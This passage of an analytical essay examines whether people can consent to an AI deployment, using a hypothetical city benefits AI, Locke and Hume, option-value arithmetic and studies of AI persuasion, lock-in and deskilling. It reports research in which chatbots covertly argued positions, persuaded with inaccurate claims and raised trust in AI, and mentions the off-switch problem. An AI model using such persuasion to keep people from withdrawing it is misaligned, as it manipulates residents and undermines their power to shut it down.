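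Locke gives the people a narrower power than Alfred's, because they can withdraw only after a breach of trust, while Alfred needs no reason. The power also belongs to the community rather than to each member. In *Of the Beginning of Political Societies*, Locke holds that someone who has expressly agreed to join a commonwealth cannot leave at will while its government lasts. A Lockean resident could not withdraw from the AI by herself, but the residents together could end its deployment after a breach of trust. This is less than premise 2 seems to require, but it still rules out a deployment that nobody could end.

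One worry is that the public would keep switching systems on and off. Locke argues that people are slow to give up arrangements they are used to, even when they admit the faults. He is probably right, which makes needless withdrawals less likely, but the same reluctance could also delay or prevent necessary ones.

### Is using AI a way of accepting it?

Most people never expressly agree to a government, but Locke says that anyone who enjoys any part of a country's territory, even by traveling freely on its highways, tacitly consents to obey its laws while there. David Hume replied in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) that consent can be implied only where people think the matter depends on their choice. He argued that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on his wages has no free choice to leave his country. Saying that the peasant consents by staying, Hume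 added, is like saying that a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep, and would drown if he left, consents to the captain's rule by remaining on board.

People sometimes make a similar argument about AI. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) infers from the growth in use of the two companies' products that a great many people would be disappointed if the companies disappeared. They surely would be, but their disappointment would not by itself show that they have accepted what the companies are doing.

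The journalist Sigal Samuel rejected that step in a 2024 essay for Vox. She notes that ChatGPT had 100 million active users two months after its launch, but argues that many users don't know the downsides of these systems, such as their energy use, and that others use them for fear of falling behind at work. She adds that consenting to a particular AI system doesn't mean consenting to the project of building AGI.

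Her point about ignorance is the weakest of these, unless companies know the downsides and keep quiet about them. Her point about pressure depends on how much pressure there is. The distinction between a product and a project seems right, because people consent to a thing as they understand it. Someone who asks a chatbot to plan her meals has consented, at most, to that use, and not to her city judging benefit claims with the same model.

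Jacobin's *Nobody Asked for AI* (2026) goes further, arguing that the AI boom comes from investors' decisions rather than consumer demand. It cites the $1 trillion that big technology companies have spent on capital investment since the boom began. But this spending doesn't settle whether customers choose freely, since people often come to want products that nobody asked for. A better example for the skeptics comes from an article in Dazed magazine. Microsoft bundled its Copilot AI into its 365 package, so people who open Word now have an AI service whether or not they wanted one. An expert quoted in the article calls this kind of integration a form of "consent collapse".

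Hume thought the truest case of tacit consent was a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its government and laws. The nearest equivalent in AI is someone who compares several chatbots, picks one and can cancel at any time. Her use is decent evidence that she accepts that service. A benefits claimant assessed by an AI system is more like Hume's man who was carried onto a ship asleep. She may never use the system herself, and might first learn that it exists from a letter refusing her claim.

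Another example from Hume shows the problem with inferring consent from use. A usurper banishes the lawful prince and rules for ten or twelve years without protest. Then the prince returns with an army and the people rejoice. They had lived quietly under the usurper because they had to, so their quiet was no evidence of consent. Using an AI that people cannot avoid is no evidence of consent either, because they would use it whether they approved or not.

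Asking people again after a few years may not help much. Hume observes that nations get used over time to rulers they first regarded as usurpers. Hartzog, in *Two AI Truths and a Lie*, expects that people will get used to AI too, and warns lawmakers about harmful things becoming normal. But people also get used to things because they turn out to be good. Their satisfaction is more informative if they could have had something else.

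### Consent to changing the climate

Geoengineering means deliberately altering the climate to counter climate change, for example by spraying sulfate particles high into the atmosphere to reflect sunlight. It is perhaps the closest case to a nationwide AI deployment that philosophers have analyzed, because it affects everyone and nobody can opt out of some versions. Pak-Hang Wong's *Consenting to Geoengineering* (2016) examines three models of consent and finds serious problems with each.

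Explicit consent requires the informed agreement of everyone affected. Nobody could collect it from the whole world, and universal agreement is implausible. It would also have to come from people who do not exist yet. Even a person who said "yes" might not have consented voluntarily if she had no way to opt out.

Implied consent is inferred from what people did in a similar situation. Under this model, people who already accept a technology with comparable risks, or show in the market that they tolerate such risks, are taken to accept geoengineering. Wong objects that this requires an objective measure of risk, and that people's values may change over time and differ between markets and politics. The model also gives great power to the experts who decide which situations are similar. Inferring that people accept a benefits AI because they use chatbots has all of these problems.

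Hypothetical consent is what people would agree to under suitable conditions, for instance if they were fully rational. It is the easiest model to apply, but since nobody has actually agreed, it is unclear why it should make a decision legitimate. If the reason is that the conditions are fair, one could appeal to fairness directly. People with very different ideas of a good life also may not accept the same conditions.

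Wong argues that the choice of consent model for geoengineering depends on which political order one believes in, and he does not conclude that consent is impossible. People who want citizens to take part directly in decisions will insist on explicit consent, while those who favor representative democracy may accept hypothetical consent to the institutions. Critics who call geoengineering illegitimate because people can't opt out have usually assumed the explicit model without defending it.

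He does not discuss how people could take consent back, and the models differ further on that question. People can withdraw explicit consent by saying so. They can withdraw implied consent only by behaving differently. If they have no alternative, they would go on "consenting" whatever they thought. Nobody can withdraw hypothetical consent, because nobody gave it. An official or a philosopher can only conclude that reasonable people would no longer agree. Anyone who wants a deployment to be permanent therefore has a motive to rely on implied or hypothetical consent, and residents have some reason to be suspicious when a council relies on nothing else.

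### Employees, minorities and later generations

Some people cannot opt out because someone else chooses the system. An employee whose company lets an AI set her shifts can quit only in the sense that Hume's peasant can emigrate. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (2026) objects that people inside the AI companies' ecosystems have "no exit and no voice", and proposes, among other things, making systems portable so that people can leave. Portability would help someone switch AI assistants, but it would do little for the employee, because her employer would still choose the system.

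A city could do better by letting any claimant ask for a caseworker instead. Each claimant could then give or withdraw consent for herself. But this works only when each case can be decided separately. If the AI ranks families for a limited number of apartments, it must compare all of them, including those who asked not to be ranked. Those families can object effectively only by acting with others. Data & Society's *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?* mentions California rideshare drivers who have begun to organize against self-driving cars, which no driver could keep off the roads by refusing to use one.

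In the *Second Treatise of Government*, Locke argues that a community can act only if its majority binds the minority, because sickness, business and differences of opinion make unanimity "next to impossible". He thinks a society that required unanimity would break up almost as soon as it formed.

Suppose the city has 100,000 voters, of whom 8,000 claim benefits. In a vote on withdrawing the AI, 90% of claimants and 30% of the other voters support withdrawal. That makes 34,800 votes for withdrawal (7,200 plus 27,600) and 65,200 against, so the AI stays. People who lose one vote can usually hope to win another, which makes majority rule easier to bear, but the claimants could lose every vote on this subject for as long as they need help with the rent.

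Locke's right of resistance is not much use to claimants. He reassures rulers that one or a few oppressed people cannot overturn a government while everyone else feels unaffected, and that the danger comes when the wrongs seem to threaten all. Claimants are in the position of those few, and other people may not notice that anything is wrong, since non-claimants misjudged claimants' views in the studies by Dong and colleagues.

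Courts can help where a system violates rights, as the Hague court did when it stopped SyRI without waiting for a majority of Dutch voters. But an AI may be harsher than claimants would like without violating any right. The city could require a separate majority among claimants, though this would let 4,001 people end a system that 100,000 share. Claimants may also disagree with each other, since one who now gets her money in two days might strongly object to waiting two months again. A milder rule would let a majority of claimants force a review and a new vote, so that the other residents would have to hear from them before deciding.

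People not yet born have no vote. Locke denies that a father can bind his children by his own agreement, and Hume uses the same point to argue that an ancient contract cannot justify a present government. Hume also observes that human generations overlap, unlike those of silkworms and butterflies, so a new generation can never choose its institutions afresh. He thinks the young must mostly conform to the institutions they find, for the sake of stability. The need for stability is a reason not to renegotiate everything at once, but it hardly justifies making any particular system permanent, and Hume accepts that every institution needs some innovation.

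Future residents cannot consent to the AI in advance, but they can refuse it once they live there, if someone can still stop it. Strictly speaking, they would not be withdrawing consent, since they never gave it. Being able to stop the AI therefore matters more to them than to the residents who had a say in the first vote.

*Maintenance Required* (Wong 2014) argues that writers on geoengineering have overlooked what happens after deployment, such as the need for maintenance. Sulfate particles fall out of the atmosphere within a couple of years, so if people stopped spraying after several decades, much of the warming the particles had been masking would arrive quickly. Later generations could then stop only by accepting terrible harm, even though no earlier generation had forbidden them to stop.

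### What could stand in for everyone's consent?

If the public can't consent unanimously, it might authorize a deployment by majority vote for a limited period, with permission ending unless a new majority renews it. Each new vote gives a say to people who have moved in, grown up or lost their jobs since the last one. It also makes the AI's supporters, rather than its opponents, responsible for winning a majority. This works only if the AI can still be withdrawn when a renewal vote fails.

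Political representation seems to depend less than individual consent does on the ability to withdraw. Wong discusses a proposal by Morrow, Kopp and Oppenheimer, who replaced informed consent with political legitimacy as their test for geoengineering. They consider a decision legitimate if the institutions making it are legitimate, represent everyone affected and respect those people's moral rights. By that standard, residents who come to dislike the benefits AI could vote out the council that bought it. But if the new council can't stop the AI either, the system they objected to stays in place. A council that acts for the residents should therefore leave its successors able to undo its decisions.

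Locke argues that people cannot authorize a representative to hand over their preservation to the absolute will of another, because they don't have that power themselves. An AI that commanded the police and the army might come close to absolute power, though an AI that administers benefits falls well short of it.

A third substitute is justification by reasons that everyone could accept, which is close to what Wong calls hypothetical consent. It can support a policy that nobody voted for, and sometimes a permanent one. The eradication of smallpox, for example, was meant to be permanent, and it is hard to think of a good reason to want the disease back. But the reasons for using a benefits AI depend on how it treats people and on what else the city could use, and both will change. When the reasons no longer hold, someone must be able to act on that. Claimants also have a stronger objection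 to a system they are stuck with than to one they could help to end, so revocability is one of the conditions on which they could reasonably accept it.

### Is accountability enough?

Hume would think that much of this discussion is wrong to start from consent. He calls consent the best and most sacred foundation of government where it exists, but he thinks it almost never does. In his view, people should obey governments because society could not survive otherwise. Saying that they promised to obey adds nothing, because the reason to keep promises is also that society needs people to keep them.

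A modern defender of the benefits AI could similarly argue that interest rates and the school curriculum, like traffic rules, don't need each citizen's consent. On this view, public policy needs accountability, meaning that those in charge must explain their decisions, submit to courts and auditors, and face consequences for their mistakes. If that is enough, premise 1 of the argument is false, and a permanent AI does not necessarily wrong people merely because they never permitted it.

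This reply is right that the consent rules of medicine would make government impossible. But premise 1 already allows people to give permission through someone entitled to act for them, so the disagreement is mostly about how far that person's authority extends. The defender's examples show that people accept policies they never consented to. But a central bank can reverse its decision on interest rates next month, and a ministry can rewrite the curriculum, so the examples don't show that people should accept policies nobody can change.

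Accountability without any power to withdraw is still better than what Hobbes offers. His subjects cannot accuse or punish the sovereign, who also decides what peace requires and which opinions people may teach. An accountable council must answer to courts and voters. But people cannot end either arrangement. If the AI wrongly refuses a claim, the claimant gets a hearing, an explanation and perhaps some back pay, but the same AI will judge her claim by the same priorities next month.

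That may be acceptable if the AI only misread her date of birth. If the problem is the AI's priorities, an auditor could check a thousand refusals and find that all of them followed the rules. Only changing or removing the system would help. An accountability process that could order this would already include most of the power to withdraw consent, because it could stop an AI that residents no longer permit.

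*All Watched Over* (2026) argues that a model's personality, however good, can never replace the democratic process. It credits the survival of the United States to checks and balances, which include ways of removing a president, rather than to the virtue of its presidents. Being able to remove those in power is roughly what Locke meant by a trust, and it is probably the closest a whole public can come to Alfred's right to change his mind. In the city, the council could hold the general power to stop the AI on the residents' behalf, and a court could hold a narrower power to stop it on behalf of claimants whose rights the majority ignores.

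## Why does the power to withdraw matter more when an AI's values differ from ours?

The power to stop its benefits AI is valuable to a council even if the council never uses it. Economists call this option value, the expected gain from being able to change a decision after learning more. Calculating it is one way to check premise 3 of the argument, that the power to withdraw matters more when an AI's values differ from ours.

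### What is the option to stop worth?

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, worked out the idea for land. A government that is unsure how much a wilderness is worth can leave it alone this year and build on it next year, but once it builds, it can't get the wilderness back. If it expects to learn more about the land's value, waiting has an extra benefit that an ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out. This is true even if the government cares only about the average result and not about risk. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, lists uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn as the three ingredients of this benefit.

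All three can be present when a city deploys an AI. Suppose the city's benefits AI produces a gain of 10 units a year if its values fit the residents' values, and a loss of 20 units a year if they do not. The council puts the chance of a misfit at 0.3 and will find out after one year whether the values fit. It plans for ten years and gives each year equal weight.

If nobody can withdraw the AI, a good fit brings 100 units over the ten years and a misfit loses 200, so the expected value is 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 200 = 10 units. If the council can withdraw the AI with no further loss, a misfit loses only the first year's 20 units, and the expected value rises to 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 20 = 64 units. The option to stop is therefore worth 54 units, more than five times the expected value of the irrevocable deployment.

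An exit cost reduces this. If leaving costs C units, the council pays it only when the AI turns out to be a misfit, so the expected value is 64 − 0.3C. With C at 100, for example, the deployment is worth 34 units. The council will pay to leave as long as C is below 180, which is what it would lose by keeping a bad AI for the other nine years. At C = 180 it gains nothing by leaving, the deployment is worth 10 units again, and the right to withdraw is worth nothing. (C may also grow the longer the city uses the AI.)

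The option to withdraw also affects whether the city should use the AI at all. If the chance of a misfit is p, irrevocable deployment is worth 100(1 − p) − 200p, which is positive only when p is below 1/3. With free withdrawal, the value is 100(1 − p) − 20p, which is positive whenever p is below 5/6. A council that thinks the chance of a misfit is one half should therefore try the AI if it can remove it later and refuse it otherwise, so the AI's supporters should want a way out as much as its opponents do.

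These numbers support premise 3, with one correction. The option to stop is worth nothing if the AI's values are certain to fit, 18 units if the chance of a misfit is 0.1, and 54 if it is 0.3. But its value peaks at 60 units when the chance is 1/3. Above that, a council without the option would not switch the AI on, and the option's value falls, reaching zero at 5/6. If the council knew that the AI would lose 20 units every year, it should never switch the AI on and would not need the power to switch it off. The power to withdraw therefore matters most when people suspect a divergence but don't know how serious it is. That would include residents who knowingly accept an AI with somewhat different priorities because it is fast, without knowing how much they will lose from the difference.

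A difference in values may go unnoticed for years, unlike a misread date of birth, because the monthly "fraud prevented" figure counts wrongful refusals as successes. Each extra year before the council notices lowers the expected value by 6 units, so noticing after five years instead of one lowers it from 64 units to 40.

The option value calculation shows how much the residents lose by giving up the power to withdraw, but it does not prove that consent without that power is invalid. At a 0.3 chance of misfit, the council still expects to gain 10 units from an irrevocable deployment, and people reasonably make similar choices when they buy nonrefundable tickets. The size of the loss indirectly supports premise 2, through Sun's point that people need to know more when more is at stake.

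### Should the city wait or start?

The government in Arrow and Fisher's model learns while it waits, whereas the council in the example learns by using the AI. This difference also explains why two economic models reach different conclusions about how quickly society should adopt AI.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy where each sector chooses between an old technology and a new one that improves faster. The new one might turn out to have very harmful uses, an event they call a disaster. If a disaster strikes, some sectors that have adopted the new technology cannot switch back. Their example is secondary education, where it may be impossible to roll back language models even if people find that they harm learning. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming, so a planner acting for society should begin with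 the sectors where the harm would be smallest and add others as confidence grows.

In their illustration, there is a 20% chance that the technology leads to a disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors using it could not switch back to the old technology, and the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. The old technology improves by 2% a year. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%. The better technology should spread more slowly because, in this model, a more capable technology also does more damage when people misuse it. Faster growth also makes distant gains more important, so a short delay matters less. Private firms would adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage.

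This caution depends entirely on irreversibility. In the model, a sector should switch when the yearly gain exceeds the expected loss, which is proportional to the chance that the sector can't switch back. If every sector could always switch back, the planner would adopt the new technology wherever it was more productive and drop it if a disaster struck.

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about harms at the same speed no matter how many sectors use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and replaces it with "learning by doing", in which people discover harms only by using the technology. In his model, the more widely people adopt a harmful AI, the more likely they are to discover that it is harmful.

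If adoption is reversible, learning by doing favors adopting faster. Even an AI that would probably do more harm than good if it could not be removed can be worth adopting, because people can keep it if it works and drop it if it doesn't. If adoption is irreversible, an optimistic planner should hold back somewhat, while a pessimistic one may have reason to adopt a little in order to learn.

The city example fits Gans's reversible case. Let b be the yearly benefit, d the yearly damage from a harmful AI before subtracting that benefit, and w the weight of the later period relative to the first. Full adoption is worthwhile if the chance of harm is below (1 + w)b / (d + wb). (The paper has a minus sign in the denominator, but the preceding step of the proof implies a plus.) With b = 10, d = 30 and w = 9 for the nine later years, the threshold is 100/120, or 5/6, as before.

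The city's numbers also show how much depends on the way people learn. The table keeps the chance of misfit at 0.3.

| What the council does | Expected value over ten years |
|---|---|
| Deploys at once and can withdraw for free | 64 |
| Tests for a year without deploying, learns whether the values fit, and deploys irrevocably only if they do | 63 |
| Irrevocably gives the AI half of the claims, then all of them after a year unless a misfit has shown up | 23 |
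| Deploys at once, irrevocably | 10 |
| Waits a year, learns nothing, then deploys irrevocably | 9 |

The third row follows Gans in assuming that an AI handling half of the claims is half as likely to reveal a misfit in the first year as one handling all of them. If it does reveal one, the council cannot undo the mistake, but the mistake is half as large.

The power to withdraw is most valuable when nobody can find out in advance how an AI will behave. If a year of testing can reveal everything, free withdrawal is worth only one unit more than waiting. But if the council can learn only by using the AI, waiting is useless, and free withdrawal is worth 41 units more than even a careful irrevocable start.

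Economists measure the benefit of waiting in two ways, and *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) shows how they are related. Arrow and Fisher's measure is the value of learning, given that one waits, which is 63 − 9 = 54 units for the city. The measure from investment theory is the net gain from waiting instead of acting now, which is 63 − 10 = 53 units. They differ by the one unit that the city expects to lose by starting a year late.

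A benefits AI probably falls between the two models. The council could run it on last year's claims, compare its decisions with the caseworkers', and see that it refuses more families. Gans warns that such tests reveal less where people change their behavior in response to AI. For example, a test in schools might show that AI makes assessment harder without showing how students will learn once they have adapted. In the city, families who expect a refusal might stop applying, and a test on old claims would not detect that.

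Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early adoption might help people learn, and they suggest studying experiments in a few sectors, so they disagree with Gans less than it first appears. But the table does not show who gains and who loses from learning by doing. Claimants may bear most of the 20 units lost in a bad first year, while taxpayers get most of the 10 units gained in a good one. A council that starts early in order to learn is running a social experiment, in van de Poel's sense, on people who may get little of the benefit.

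### What if people stop wanting to withdraw?

These calculations all assume that residents who discover a misfit will want the AI gone. They also assume that the AI will let people stop it, a problem researchers study with a model called the off-switch game. Suppose there is a 50% chance that living with a divergent AI makes residents content with it, so that they never use their power to withdraw. The deployment is then worth 37 units instead of 64, the same loss that an exit cost of 90 would cause.

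That calculation treats the residents' contentment as a mistake, but someone could reply that the misfit has disappeared. If residents sincerely come to give fraud as much weight as the AI's decisions do, the AI is now doing what they want. We can't use the arithmetic to decide whether to count their old values or their new ones.

Dougherty discusses a case by the philosopher Andy Egan that raises the same problem. In Egan's version of the Odysseus story, the song changes Odysseus's goals but leaves him sane. Odysseus had told his crew to keep him tied up because he longed to get home to his wife and son. After hearing the "Subtle Sirens", he would rather stay and listen, and he calmly asks the crew to untie him.

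Dougherty thinks the crew must untie Odysseus, because otherwise they are in effect kidnapping a rational man, even though he agreed to it earlier. Dougherty sees no important difference between Odysseus and Alfred, who lost his nerve about the earring. Most of the audience at a philosophy conference disagreed, voting 27 to 10 in a casual show of hands that the crew may keep Odysseus tied up.

A show of hands does not record anyone's reasons, but the split is fairly easy to explain. Dougherty looks at the state Odysseus is in when he asks for release, and finds nothing wrong with it. Those who disagree may be looking at how he got there. The song gave him no reason to prefer the island to his family, and the preference will pass once the ship sails on. For AI, it matters which of these two facts explains their objection. If they object because the change is temporary, then a lasting change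 in residents' values would be acceptable, but if they object because the song bypassed his judgment, a lasting change would be worse.

In the first vote, residents might instruct the council to remove the AI if it refuses more than a certain share of families, "even if we have come to like it by then". If the AI exceeds that limit two years later, but residents have grown fond of it and vote to keep it, Dougherty's reasoning suggests that the council should follow the new vote. The majority at the conference would presumably want to know what made the residents fond of it. Even on Dougherty's view, the new vote must meet the usual conditions for valid consent, so it would not count if the supplier had won it by lying.

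### How well can chatbots change minds?

AI can change what people think in conversation, so the Sirens are more than a philosopher's example. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In three of them, people rated a British policy proposal, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with an AI or a human who tried to change their view, and rated it again. On a scale of 0 to 100, the AI moved people 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. In the fourth, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and talking to a canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

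The AI seems to have won mainly by saying more. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted well how much people changed their views, and inaccurate claims were about as effective as accurate ones. Participants mostly couldn't tell when their partner was making things up.

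Among people the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers detected no effect on a new donation after about four and a half months.

People in these experiments had signed up to discuss a set topic, which is not how most people use a chatbot. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to ordinary use. They built their own chatbot and recruited registered voters in three American states. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 of these voters into groups. For one group, they secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other groups used an unmodified chatbot for the same eight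 weeks, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

Eight weeks of covert argument shifted people's views on basic income by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation shifted them by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the covert argument would shift the result by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by about 21, though the 1-point estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The covert chatbot had few chances to argue. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested conversation topics to the platform, 40% of the covert group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income.

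Evidence from outside the lab is also reassuring so far, though thin. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no sign of superhuman persuasion in the real world. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, thinks AI's advantage over professionals probably does not extend beyond the lab, but warns that it is surprisingly hard to know how persuasive current systems are.

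### Do these results apply to support for the AI itself?

Participants in these experiments were never asked whether they wanted to keep the AI they were using. The topics were government policies and a charity, and the participants had little to lose by changing their minds about the chatbot.

In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that either praised it or gave a balanced account. The praise made people more favorable to social media by 0.168 standard deviations, and a smaller effect remained three weeks later. A chatbot can therefore improve people's opinion of a technology, at least when they discuss that technology with it. Participants' trust in the researchers' chatbot also rose during the first month, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale, but this was before the researchers randomly divided them into groups, and it may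 only mean that people were getting used to a tool that worked.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had an AI argue for a conspiracy theory with some people who were unsure about it, and against the theory with others. Those who heard the case for the conspiracy afterward reported more trust in AI than those who heard the case against it. So trust in AI does not reliably track whether an AI is telling the truth. But later corrections undid the change in people's beliefs about the conspiracy.

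Support for an AI might be easier to influence than views on basic income. The covert chatbot had to wait for its subject to come up, but a claimant who asks the city's chatbot why her claim failed has raised the subject herself, so her conversation might be more like the openly persuasive one. But Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because few Americans have firm views on it. A family that has lost its housing support would be hard to talk out of what it knows about the AI, though most residents haven't had that experience.

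The fact that the effects fade is only partly reassuring, because a vote takes place on a particular day. If 60% of voters wanted to withdraw the AI and opinion shifted 21 points toward keeping it just before the vote, only 39% would still support withdrawal. This would require nearly everyone to have a persuasive conversation with the AI at the right moment, which seems unlikely for now. It would still be unwise for a council to make residents talk to the AI before voting on it.

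### Can people and AI reinforce each other's beliefs?

A chatbot might also entrench opinions without anyone telling it to persuade. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) describe a loop in which AI models learn opinions from people, repeat them back, and then learn from the people they have influenced. They use "lock-in" to mean that an idea becomes dominant and persistent while the alternatives fade.

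In their mathematical model, one AI and many people all try to estimate the same unknown quantity. Each person makes her own noisy observations and consults the AI, whose opinion combines everyone's. People treat the AI's opinion as independent evidence, although it already contains their own. They therefore count their own evidence twice and become overconfident. The AI then learns from their inflated confidence, and the cycle repeats.

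The outcome depends on how much the people and the AI trust each other. Let n be the number of people, a the weight the AI gives to each person's opinion, and h the weight each person gives to the AI's. If n × a × h is less than 1, everyone eventually reaches the truth. If it is more than 1, they are certain not to, because confidence from the loop grows faster than the evidence people gather for themselves. With 100 people, the product exceeds 1 when both weights are a little above 0.1. In the city, something similar might happen if the chatbot told residents that most people were satisfied with the benefits AI, residents treated this as new evidence, and the next satisfaction survey went into the chatbot's training data.

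The model leaves out a good deal, including conversations between people and the possibility that they realize the AI is repeating their own views. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to trust each opinion less as a group gets larger, so a big population does not automatically exceed the threshold. They also ran simulations in which 100 artificial agents repeatedly consulted an AI authority about a controversial question. On all four questions tested, the agents' views ended up close together near one extreme. The agents were language models playing people, though, and may be more easily led than people are.

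To study real users, the researchers analyzed 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and versions of ChatGPT over about a year. They measured how varied the concepts in users' messages were, focusing on morality, politics and religion. Variety fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 Turbo users. The trend bent downward at each of the three model updates they could study, as we would expect from a feedback loop. When they followed the heaviest users individually, all six estimates pointed toward less variety, but only two were statistically significant.

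The researchers describe this as early evidence and are not sure what caused the drops. People might have started using the new versions for different tasks without changing their opinions. The data also don't show whether users wanted to keep the AI. The study gives a plausible account of how a population could stop noticing a problem, but it hasn't shown that this is happening.

### Don't all technologies change what people want?

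A skeptic could say that none of this is special to AI. Cars changed where people wanted to live, and few people who grew up with smartphones would vote to abolish them, but we don't usually conclude that their acceptance is worthless. Part of Dougherty's case for letting people withdraw consent is that their values tend to mature, so it would be odd to respect changes of mind only when they go against the AI.

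The skeptic is right that a change in preferences is not suspicious in itself. Residents who like the AI better after seeing honest claimants get their money in two days have learned something. But it matters how the change comes about. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. A supplier that wins residents over with invented figures is manipulating them, whether a person or a chatbot presents the figures.

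Some cases are in between. Users were free to reject the covert chatbot's arguments, but they didn't know that the researchers had told it to take the other side. The distinction also helps less when people cannot check what they hear. Participants in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues were free to reject any claim, but they were bad at spotting the false ones.

Car makers advertise, but drivers can judge a car without asking it for advice. People who ask a chatbot whether their city should keep using AI, by contrast, are getting information from the kind of product they are judging. The answer may still be right, and a good chatbot might explain the case for withdrawal better than the council would. But residents cannot tell how good the answer is unless they can compare it with something else, such as results from caseworkers who still handle some of the claims. If residents had both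 sets of results and still preferred the AI, it would be hard to dismiss their preference as the result of persuasion.

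## How does economic dependence raise the cost of withdrawal?

Residents can compare the AI's decisions with caseworkers' decisions only while the city still employs caseworkers. Once the AI does most of the work, paying caseworkers to do it too looks wasteful, and a council short of money will be tempted to stop. Economic dependence exists when people can no longer do the work acceptably without the AI because the skills, the staff or the alternatives are gone.

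### How the exit cost grows

This dependence can grow without anyone planning it. In the first year after a city automates benefits work, the remaining caseworkers handle appeals and unusual cases and lose practice with ordinary ones. Then fewer people train for the job. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) calls this "anticipatory disinvestment". When people expect machines to take over a task, they have less reason to learn it, which makes the takeover more likely and more necessary. A student who expects the city to automate benefits work will choose another career, even if the city still has vacancies.

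Next, the council dismantles the old process by giving up the office lease, cancelling the case-management software and rewriting the forms for a machine. Other people and businesses start to rely on the AI's output. Landlords who know that the city pays within two days stop asking claimants for deposits, and a bank offers advances on approved claims. Nobody asked the landlords, claimants or bank about adopting the AI, but they would all lose something if the council withdrew it.

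Competition makes withdrawal even harder. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to fall behind those that hand more control to AI. A city faces little of this pressure, since few people would move away because of what it spends on processing benefit claims. A private insurer would face much more, because its rivals could undercut it as soon as it went back to human claims handlers.

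Suppose the city's exit cost rises by 30 units for each year it uses the AI. As before, the council plans for ten years, and an AI whose values don't fit the residents' loses the city 20 units a year. Withdrawing at the end of year t then costs 30t units and avoids a loss of 20 × (10 − t) units.

| End of year | Exit cost | Loss avoided by leaving | Net gain from leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 180 | 150 |
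| 2 | 60 | 160 | 100 |
| 3 | 90 | 140 | 50 |
| 4 | 120 | 120 | 0 |
| 5 | 150 | 100 | −50 |
| 6 | 180 | 80 | −100 |

After year 4, the council would lose more by withdrawing the AI than by keeping it, although the AI does as much harm in year 5 as it did in year 1. A sensible council that discovers the misfit at the end of year 5 will keep the AI and lose another 100 units, because withdrawing it would mean losing 150.

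The growing exit cost also makes it more important to notice a misfit early, which illustrates Collingridge's dilemma. With free withdrawal, each extra year before the council noticed lowered the deployment's expected value by 6 units. With the growing exit cost, each extra year lowers it by 15, which is 0.3 × (20 + 30). The deployment is worth 55 units if the council notices after one year but only 10 if it notices after four, the same as if nobody could ever withdraw the AI.

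The result depends on some questionable assumptions. The window closes partly because the ten-year plan is running out. If the council always looked ten years ahead, leaving would avoid a loss of 200 units whenever it happened, and would still be worthwhile at the end of year 6. Exit costs might also level off, since once a city has lost all its caseworkers, it has little more to lose. If they stopped rising at 90 units, leaving would be worthwhile through year 5. If both changes held, the window would never close. The result therefore depends heavily on how fast exit costs grow and whether they stop growing.

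### Do people lose their skills?

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centers that introduced an AI for spotting polyps in late 2021 and then used it on randomly chosen days. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

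Doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4% of 795 patients before and in 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average.

Something other than reliance on the AI may have lowered the doctors' detection rate on all days. Even with the AI on, they found growths in 25.3% of patients, fewer than they had found without any AI a few months earlier, though this gap was not statistically significant after adjustment. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program in January 2022, the centers took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors or different patients could explain part of the fall. Budzyń and colleagues still found a decline after adjusting for patients'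 age and sex, but they ask for better-designed trials before anyone generalizes from it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, identifies no other study with direct evidence that doctors lose skills from using AI.

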